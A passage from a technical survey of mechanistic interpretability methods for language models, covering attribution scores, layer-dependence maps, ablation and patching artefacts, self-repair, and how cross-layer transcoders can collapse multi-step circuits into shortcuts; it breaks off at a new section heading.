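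On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. If both methods are meant to estimate the same patching effects, they can't both be accurate. At least one must have a rank correlation of 0.82 or less with the true effects, and possibly much less, but we can't tell which one from this comparison.

Li and Subramani also built a circuit for each task from components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. This may be partly because EAP-IG tends to select certain kinds of component. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5%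 of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. The EAP-IG circuits also drew more on early layers than the RelP circuits did, which matters for anyone looking for connections across many layers.

Scores also vary between examples. A task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components chosen for a single example with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with RelP. Components that appeared in every example's circuit covered only 38.5% of them on average with EAP-IG. For individual neurons, the task circuit covered about 4% with either method.

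Li and Subramani chose components rather than edges, so a circuit in their study keeps all the edges that the full graph has between the chosen components. This is enough for ablating whole components. But a wiring diagram built this way from the three-component chain would include A, B and C, and would therefore show the false edge from A to C along with the two real ones. Low agreement between component scores is also only indirect evidence about how well the methods rank edges.

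### Maps of dependence between layers

Researchers can also separate direct from relayed effects at the level of whole layers, which makes it feasible to analyse a large model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this for the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions.

In their first experiment, they skipped one layer s and let the change propagate. Write c(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) for what layer l adds to the stream in the normal run, and c̄(l) for what it adds when layer s is missing. The effect on a later layer is

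‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖.

This measure compares the layers' own updates, so simple carry-over doesn't affect it. Csordás and colleagues plotted its maximum over all tokens and prompts for every pair of layers. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on the layers after it. The effects were much weaker in the second half, although skipping those layers changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping earlier ones.

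A bright square in this map shows that skipping the earlier layer affects the later one, but not that the later layer reads the earlier one directly. An 80-layer model in which each layer reads only the output of the layer just before it would have 79 direct connections. But skipping any layer could affect every layer above it, so the map could have up to 3,160 bright squares.

The second experiment removes these relays. Csordás and colleagues removed layer s's contribution from a later layer's input and measured how that layer's own contribution changed, without passing the change on. This is close to path patching with everything in between frozen, except that it deletes the contribution instead of replacing it with one from another prompt. The resulting map is mostly dark, with sparse bright spots, some of which connect layers that are far apart.

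The formula printed in the preprint doesn't match this description. It gives the altered input as h(l) − h(s), but h(s) is the entire stream on entering layer s, not what layer s adds. For the very next layer, the subtraction would leave only layer s's contribution, which is the one thing the experiment is supposed to remove. The input that fits the description is

h(l) − c(s) = h(l) − (h(s+1) − h(s)).

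The printed formula would delete the token embedding and the output of every layer before s, which would probably disrupt most later layers badly. The sparse maps fit the description better, so the formula is probably an error in the text.

### How much a bright spot shows

Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a late layer might be needed only rarely, when a problem calls for deep computation. Taking the maximum shows weak connections more reliably than strong ones. If even the largest effect over all the tokens is small, the later layer hardly depends on the earlier one in those ten problems, but a large maximum may come from a single unusual token.

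The maximum also rises with the number of tokens. If an irrelevant layer's effect were normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest of 1,000 independent measurements would average about 0.26. Dividing by the later layer's usual contribution can also mislead, because a negligible change can come out as 100% where that contribution is tiny. The map also has no chance level to compare the spots with, even though it covers thousands of layer pairs.

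A suitable control would subtract a random vector of the same length as c(s) from the later layer's input and take the maximum in the same way. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers' contributions, relative to the stream, drop sharply around the middle of the model. Removing a small vector will usually have less effect than removing a large one, so the faint second half of the map could reflect the size of the contributions as much as whether later layers use them. Matching the control vector's length would separate these two explanations. Repeating the measurement with normalisation frozen would also help.

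### Restricting the measurement to later tokens

Csordás and colleagues repeated both experiments with a cut at a random position in the text. They removed the layer's contribution only at tokens up to the cut and measured the effect only at tokens after it. Any effect must therefore have crossed the cut through attention.

Without propagation, only the later layer's own attention can carry the effect from tokens before the cut to tokens after it. The layer's queries after the cut are unchanged because the residual stream at those tokens is unchanged. A bright spot on the map must therefore come from the keys or values the layer computes at earlier tokens, so it can only reflect key- or value-composition. In the IOI circuit, such a map could detect the value-composition from head 3.0 to head 7.9, but it would miss the query-composition from 7.9 to 9.9.

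The restriction is less informative when the change propagates. Attention must have carried the signal across the cut, but any layer between the two could have done so. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction at the current token and doesn't compute intermediate results for later ones. They interpret the sparse spots in the local map as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads, which is plausible, but a spot in the map doesn't identify the mechanism.

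The first token's extreme activations could confound the results here, because that token always lies before the cut and many heads attend to it. Removing the layer that creates these activations could disturb attention throughout the text, and the map would then show that layer as a source for many later layers. An easy way to check for this would be to leave the first token intact.

### Do other models show the same pattern?

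Later studies have mostly replicated the weak influence of late layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the skipping experiment on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found a similar decline in the second half at every size. *From Words to Amino Acids* applied it to seven families of protein models, using 40 protein sequences. Many of these models don't process their input from left to right, so the experiment skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on masked tokens elsewhere. Late layers again had little influence in most models, but in ESM3 the weakest effects were mainly in the early layers.

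Both studies let the change propagate, so they don't test the sparse long-range spots. Csordás and colleagues found such spots in other Llama and Qwen models, but their arrangement varied between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly used one another's output from previous tokens, and a single later layer took in information from many of them at once. A long-range connection in one model is therefore weak evidence for one at the same relative depth in another.

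Each spot also covers many possible edges. Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads, so there are 4,096 pairs of heads between any two layers, not counting the MLPs. To find which pairs account for a bright spot, an analyst would have to patch the paths between individual heads, freeze the MLPs as well, and replace outputs with ones recorded on altered prompts instead of deleting them.

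## How interventions can create or hide a connection

Researchers patch and ablate components to learn how a model works without interference. But these interventions put the model into a state that may never occur naturally. The model's response can then suggest a connection it doesn't normally use, or hide one that it does.

### Choosing a replacement value

The result of an ablation depends on whether the analyst replaces the component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input.

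Zero seems neutral, but it can be an extreme value for a particular component. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 8 on a matching false one, and later components use the difference. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for judging replacement values in such cases. Let a be the activation on the current prompt, a′ the activation on the matching prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. Inserting the value v then gives a dose of

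λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite prompt. For the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 9 / (8 − 10) = −9, so it inserts the signal for "false" at nine times its normal strength. For the false statement, the dose is +9, so the ablation makes the original signal nine times as strong. Zero ablation, although intended to delete the signal, therefore pushes the neuron far towards "false" on both prompts.

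Mean ablation usually gives smaller doses, which average near zero over a balanced set of prompts but can still be large for individual prompts. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 8.5, the true statement above gets a dose of −0.5, but a true statement with an activation of 9.1, whose false partner has 8.9, gets a dose of −5. The average can also be a value that the component never outputs. A head that writes +1 when a name came first and −1 when it came second has an average of 0, which it may not output on any prompt.

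When an analyst replaces a component's output with one recorded on another input, the replacement is at least a value the component really produces. But the size of the change depends on which input the analyst draws, and the rest of the residual stream still comes from the original prompt, so the combination may be new to the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. They prove that something similar happens for almost every shape; the exception is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

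Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in trained models. They tried adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, swapping a subspace found by training, and replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than one natural sample is from another. The researchers stress that this alone doesn't make the conclusions drawn with these methods wrong.

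### When an unnatural state matters

A shift away from natural activations is harmless to most conclusions if later layers ignore the direction of the shift. It causes trouble when it activates components that would have stayed silent on real inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that shows how. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
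- unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and an analyst adds this vector to the class B inputs to see whether the network then assigns them to class A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
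|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention succeeds on both class B inputs. On the first, however, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so an edge drawn through unit 3 would be an artefact.

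Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In this example it disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. But the correction also removes the effect on the second class B input, even though that effect went through unit 1, which real class A inputs use. In both cases the nearest mixture is the average of the two class A inputs, and the network doesn't assign this average to class A (last row of the table). The correction therefore replaces one unnatural state with another. Mean ablation can fail in the same way.

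A simpler check might be to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones and distrust the results when the distance is large. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes later activations beyond their usual range. Switching a pathway off shows whether the answer produced by an intervention depended on it.

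An intervention's distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether it relied on a planted pathway. In one of Liu and Chen's tasks, the model had to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Among interventions that gave the intended answer, they scored how well two common distance measures identified those that had needed a planted pathway, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that used planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one.

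Liu and Chen got better results by looking at what happens after the intervention. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, then repeat the intervention with every such neuron held within its range. If D is the logit difference after the intervention and D′ the logit difference with the neurons held in range, then for an intervention that makes D positive

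hidden-pathway contribution = max(0, D − D′) / typical natural margin.

A value above 1 means that unusual activity contributed more than the model's typical margin between the two answers. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neurons instead of single neurons helped on some models and tasks but not others.

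In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had a contribution above 1. This suggests that obvious failures are rare, but the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which planted pathways kept each neuron in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can't rule out a problem with an intervention on the edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, which directly affects attention. A practical check for such an edge is to repeat the intervention with values from many real prompts and see whether the later head's queries and attention stay within their range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer.

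### Restoring a component and removing it

Even a realistic replacement value can give a misleading result, because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The residual stream carries information around every component, so patching one component always leaves the rest of its layer's input and output as they were. Suppose a component writes m, everything that bypasses it supplies b, and the output is

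y = ReLU(m + b − 1).

Both m and b are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Restoring component m during a run on the altered prompt leaves the output at 0, so m appears to have no effect. Removing m from a run on the original prompt lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the output appears to depend entirely on m. Both measurements are correct, but the first tests whether m is sufficient to restore the output, while the second tests whether m is necessary for it.

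Vaidvanathan and colleagues use causal mediation analysis to relate the two. Writing Y(m, b) for the output, they split the total effect of changing the prompt into three parts:

- **Pure indirect effect (PIE)** = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), the effect of restoring only the component.
- **Pure direct effect (PDE)** = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the effect of restoring only what bypasses it.
- **Interaction (INT)** = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0), the part that neither produces alone.

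In the example, PIE and PDE are both 0 and INT is 1, so the whole effect is interaction. A "direct" effect here is one that bypasses the component, not a direct connection between two components. Removing the component from a normal run measures PIE + INT, while restoring it in an altered run measures only PIE.

The interaction can also be negative. If the output is the smaller of m + b and 1, either signal alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Restoring m when both signals are absent raises the output by 1, but removing m when both are present leaves it unchanged, so the interaction is −1.

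For a smooth model, the interaction has a simple form:

INT = δ(M)ᵀ H̄ δ(B).

The vectors δ(M) and δ(B) are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass between the two prompts. H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output, so it measures how nonlinear the later computation is. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the relevant range, and it tends to be small if the two prompts barely differ. In GPT-2 small, changing one word from singular to plural in a subject–verb agreement task gave almost the same ranking of heads either way, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For IOI prompts altered to contain three different names, the correlation was only 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

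The chain of heads from the IOI circuit shows how large the disagreement can be for individual components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged these effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

| Head | Restoring (PIE) | Removing (PIE + INT) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 7.9, S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.991 | 0.794 |
| 9.9, name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |

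Of the model's 144 heads, head 9.9 ranks first by the effect of restoring it and twelfth by the effect of removing it. Head 3.0 ranks sixty-third by restoration and fifth by removal, because its signal is useful only if other heads are also in the right state. A search for connections using restoration alone would probably miss the start of the chain.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against subtracting the interaction and treating what remains as the component's true effect. Ranking heads by PIE leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads outside the top 26, although all nine belong to the original 26-head circuit. Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. When they only swapped the two names, the two rankings nearly agreed, but the ranking from removing heads then left all four induction heads outside the top 26. The altered prompt still contained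 a repeated name, so the comparison could reveal little about which heads detect repetition.

Ablating head 7.9 reduces the measured effect of removing head 3.0 by 0.099, from 0.544 to about 0.445. This is consistent with 7.9 passing on part of the signal from 3.0. But it isn't specific evidence for that connection, because all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head show a reduction, and ablating head 8.6 reduces the effect of removing 3.0 more than ablating 7.9 does. The result also doesn't show whether 7.9 receives the signal directly.

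Interactions between larger groups can even change the sign of an ablation's effect. Ablating all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. A single importance score for those heads would be misleading.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic. For a single component, this requires measuring four runs: the normal run, the altered run, a run with the component restored, and a run with it removed. If restoring and removing the component give different results, the analyst should describe the conditions under which it matters, then patch it together with other components to find which ones create those conditions.

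### When later components compensate

Removing a useful component should cost at least as much as it contributes directly to the answer, and more if later components also depend on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that it often costs less. They ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. For each prompt, they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. They then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer, before and after the ablation:

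compensation = Σ (direct contribution after ablation − direct contribution before).

Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with the later layers together restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation would therefore make a layer that directly contributed 1 logit appear to contribute only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2. DeepMind trained the model in this experiment without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

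Some of the compensation came from attention layers that contributed more after the ablation, and some from MLPs that suppressed the top answer less than before. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the MLP behaviour anti-erasure, because removing an early component also stops later ones from erasing its output.

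This early work is now mostly of historical interest, but the distinction between erasure and backup still matters for tracing connections. Suppose an early component writes 1 to a logit. In one network, a later component erases 70% of it. In another, the later component writes nothing unless the early one is missing, in which case it writes 0.7 itself.

| Intervention | Logit with an eraser | Logit with a backup |
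|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 |
| Remove the early component | 0 | 0.7 |
| Remove the early component, later one frozen | −0.7 | 0 |
| Remove only the later component | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the early component lowers the logit by 0.3 in both networks, but this number alone understates what the component writes. Removing it while the later component is frozen lowers the logit by 1 in both, which is its direct contribution. Either of the last two interventions distinguishes the networks. Removing only the later component raises the logit from 0.3 to 1 in the first network but doesn't change it in the second. Removing both components lowers the logit by 0.3 in the first network and by 1 in the second.

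*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies compensation as overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce a behaviour. This roughly describes a backup but not an eraser, which works against the answer and could never produce it alone.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair comes from opposition that is already present in the intact model. They point out that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that changes gradually. They therefore varied the dose of a signal in four language models that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and measured how the contribution of later components changed with the dose λ. They found that a straight line fitted well:

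contribution = own + γλ.

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ measures the response to the earlier signal. A negative γ means the component becomes more helpful as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

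These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the directions tested. But a straight line doesn't show that a component opposed the signal in the intact model, since a backup could contribute nothing there and then grow in proportion to the loss. Measuring the component's contribution in the intact model distinguishes these cases, and in these models some of the directions opposed the verdict while others did nothing. The researchers also chose directions that write words related to truth and falsehood, so the large share of negative slopes may not hold for other components. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation therefore goes further than the evidence from one main task supports.

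Normalisation, which Rushing and Nanda identified as one source of self-repair, can also cause part of the response. For the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it explained at most 4.5%.

Researchers seem to have used the label "backup" too broadly in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads because their direct effect was large enough after the name movers were ablated, but a head can meet that criterion without its effect having grown. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of removing each head with the name movers present and absent. That effect changed by less than 0.02 for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers. Other heads did respond, including head 10.2, where the effect of removal rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2, which went from harming the answer to helping it.

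Joint ablation can reveal unsuspected redundancy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the second and third MLPs of GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes a war's dates with a later year. Removing them separately lowered the score by 0.374 and 0.517, or 0.891 in total, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. The extra 0.216 suggests that each partly makes up for the loss of the other.

An analyst who finds that an edge has little effect should repeat the intervention with the later components frozen at their normal outputs. If the effect grows, those components may have been compensating for the intervention. Freezing also creates a mixed state, because the later components still respond to a signal that has been removed. The analyst should therefore also ablate the suspected compensators, both alone and together with the original component.

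### Patching a direction the model does not use

Patching a single direction can create an effect that replacing the whole activation would not, even though patching one direction seems more precise. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can happen. This requires one direction that carries information but has no effect on the output, and a second, dormant direction that could affect the output but doesn't vary between natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build on this argument, as do Liu and Chen.

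A two-coordinate example is enough to reconstruct the argument. The first coordinate is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every natural input, though a later component would choose a plural verb if it were positive. An analyst wants to transfer "plural" from the source activation s = (1, 0) to the target activation t = (−1, 0), and patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

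patched activation = t + [v · (s − t)] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now positive, and the model chooses a plural verb. The diagonal direction also separates plural from singular subjects on natural inputs, so it appears to both represent the subject's number and control the verb. Yet patching either coordinate alone does not change the verb, and neither does replacing the whole activation with the source activation. The patch used a difference in the first coordinate, which the model ignores, to give the second coordinate a value it never normally has.

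Gradient descent can find such directions without anyone intending it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping its value between two prompts changes the answer as the analyst predicts. The training rewards only the answer, regardless of which pathway produces it. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, and between 81% and 100% of the successful DAS interventions got most of their effect from those pathways.

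When distributed alignment search (DAS) was barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal in GPT-2 small, it still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples, but planted pathways supplied most of the effect in every successful case. When DAS was free to use the real signal, penalising unusual later activations cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5% in a comparison on GPT-2 small. In the restricted searches, the remaining successes still relied almost entirely on planted pathways despite the penalty.

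In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how often such constructions arise in practice, according to Liu and Chen. Planted pathways can't settle this, because they show only what happens when a convenient shortcut exists. Results from unmodified models give the reply some support. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, even when it couldn't use the direction with the most variance or the one that ordinary DAS had found. These restricted searches produced 2,232 successes across the three tasks, and the hidden-pathway test found none that relied on neurons outside their natural range. A likely explanation is that the real signal extends over more than a few directions, which Liu and Chen connect with the reply by Wu and colleagues.

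In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement under the same restriction had a hidden-pathway contribution above 1. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because clamping can overestimate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later components react to the clamping. The test would also miss most pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range. It is therefore unclear how common the problem is in real models.

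A direction can be partly genuine. Suppose the second coordinate normally varies a little, so that plural subjects give (1, 0.2) and singular ones (−1, −0.2). The diagonal patch from plural to singular now gives (0.2, 1.0). The model does use the second coordinate, but the patch has made it five times larger than it is on any natural input. It would therefore be wrong to call the direction an illusion, even though the measured effect greatly exaggerates the strength of the connection.

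Patching the used and unused parts separately exposes both cases. In the first example, the second coordinate has no effect when patched alone. In the second, it has an effect at its natural size of 0.2. The two parts are easiest to separate inside an MLP, where a single output matrix determines which parts of the hidden activation can reach the residual stream. Many later components read the residual stream, and together they may use all of it. An analyst can still replace the whole activation there with one from a real prompt, and be suspicious of a direction if patching it has a much larger effect than the full replacement.

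## Replacement models that skip intermediate steps

Many researchers now build a more interpretable copy of a network, called a replacement model, and trace circuits in it instead of intervening on the network's own heads and neurons. This works only if the copy computes its outputs in the same way as the original. But a replacement model can skip intermediate steps and still produce the right output, and the resulting circuit then has a direct connection between distant layers where the original network takes two or more steps.

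### From transcoders to cross-layer transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe what an activation contains, but they make it hard to trace how an MLP turned one set of features into another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* attributes this difficulty to each feature typically combining a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoders avoid the problem by imitating the whole MLP, so an analyst can follow their features without looking inside the original MLP.

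A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together, and each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let x(l) be the stream that the features of layer l read and y(l) the output of that layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues define the feature activations a(l) and the predicted output ŷ(l) as

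a(l) = JumpReLU( E(l) x(l) )

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

E(l) contains the encoder vectors of layer l, and D(k→l) contains the decoder vectors with which features in layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c ‖d(i)‖ a(i) ).

The first sum runs over layers and measures the error in the predicted MLP outputs. The second runs over features and penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on each token. The vector d(i) joins all the decoder vectors of feature i, and the researcher chooses the constants λ and c. The loss does not require a feature in layer 1 to influence layer 9 through the same steps as in the original model.

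During training, the features take the original model's residual stream as input. When the transcoder replaces every MLP, later features instead receive a stream that already contains the errors of earlier ones. When Ameisen and colleagues did this in their 18-layer model, using the largest transcoder they had trained for it (10 million features), the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the figure for ordinary text could differ.

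### Attribution graphs and error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation scales.
2. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder, keeping the attention patterns and scales fixed at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

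The third step makes the local replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, the added terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. This match is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder whose features never became active would match just as well, since the added terms would supply every MLP output.

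With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph draws these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the output logits and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one ends there. Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

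Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out the computation that determines where the model attends. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head can find "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on such a prompt has edges running straight from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended there. In the IOI circuit, head 7.9 affects head 9.9 by changing its query, so an attribution graph would leave out that connection too.

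### Why one feature writes to many layers

Because the residual stream grows with depth, a model has to keep strengthening early information that later layers still need. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of strengthening as a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues give for one prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

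This is a real simplification when several layers do the same thing, but the Copenhagen example involved more than repetition. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature strengthened each other. Neither step appears in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also takes these steps, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

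### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with hand-set weights, where the true circuit is known. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. There are two MLP layers and no attention, and the residual stream has a separate direction for each of the nine values involved. The first layer computes

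e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, both XORs are true. In the first layer, e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer gives i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If only one XOR were true, the intermediate values would sum to 1 and i would be 0. The original inputs are still in the stream when the second layer runs, but that layer reads only e, f, g and h.

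The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false.

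A simplified feature shows how this is possible:

F = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3).

On the traced input, F = 4 − 3 = 1. On the other 15 inputs, the sum is at most 2, so F = 0. If the feature's first decoder writes 1 to e and h, and its second decoder writes 1 to i, the feature reproduces both layers on the traced input. An attribution graph would show a direct edge from F to i and no edges from e or h to i, although the original network computes i from e and h alone.

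Three similar features cover the other inputs that make the expression true. The table compares the value of i in the original network with its value in a replacement that computes i from these four features. In every row except the last, the change starts from the traced input.

| Change | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Change a to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set e to 0 before the second layer reads it | 0 | 1 |
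| New input: a = 2, b = −1, c = d = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two agree on i for all 16 training inputs, so no test on those inputs alone could tell them apart. They give different values of i when someone alters the intermediate step or uses an input unlike those in training.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network found the right circuit. Their second-layer features could also have read a, b, c and d from the stream, but their encoders learned nonzero weights only for the four intermediate values.

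### Why the loss favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty rises only a little when an already active feature writes to additional layers. Suppose an active feature has one decoder and c‖d‖a = 1. Its penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is tanh(1) = 0.76. Adding a second decoder of the same length makes the concatenated decoder vector √2 times as long, which raises the penalty to tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Activating a separate feature in the second layer instead would bring the total to 1.52. With 16 equal decoders, the concatenated vector is only four times as long as one of them, and a single feature's penalty never exceeds 1.

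A transcoder can learn a lookup table even though this usually takes many more features than a computation in steps, because the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist, and large transcoders have millions. A lookup table is probably impractical when a computation has too many possible inputs to list. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and the researchers accept that such shortcuts may not be feasible for much of what a language model does.

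One proposed fix is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoders instead of measuring the length of the joined vector. This may not achieve much if the sum stays inside the tanh. For the feature above with four equal decoders, the value inside the tanh would rise from 2 to 4, but the penalty would rise only from 0.96 to 0.999. That could be why someone who tried the change while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little difference in the distribution of active features across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would rule out the longest false edges and greatly reduce the compute needed for training, but a two-step computation within those layers could still collapse into one step.

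### Evidence from language models

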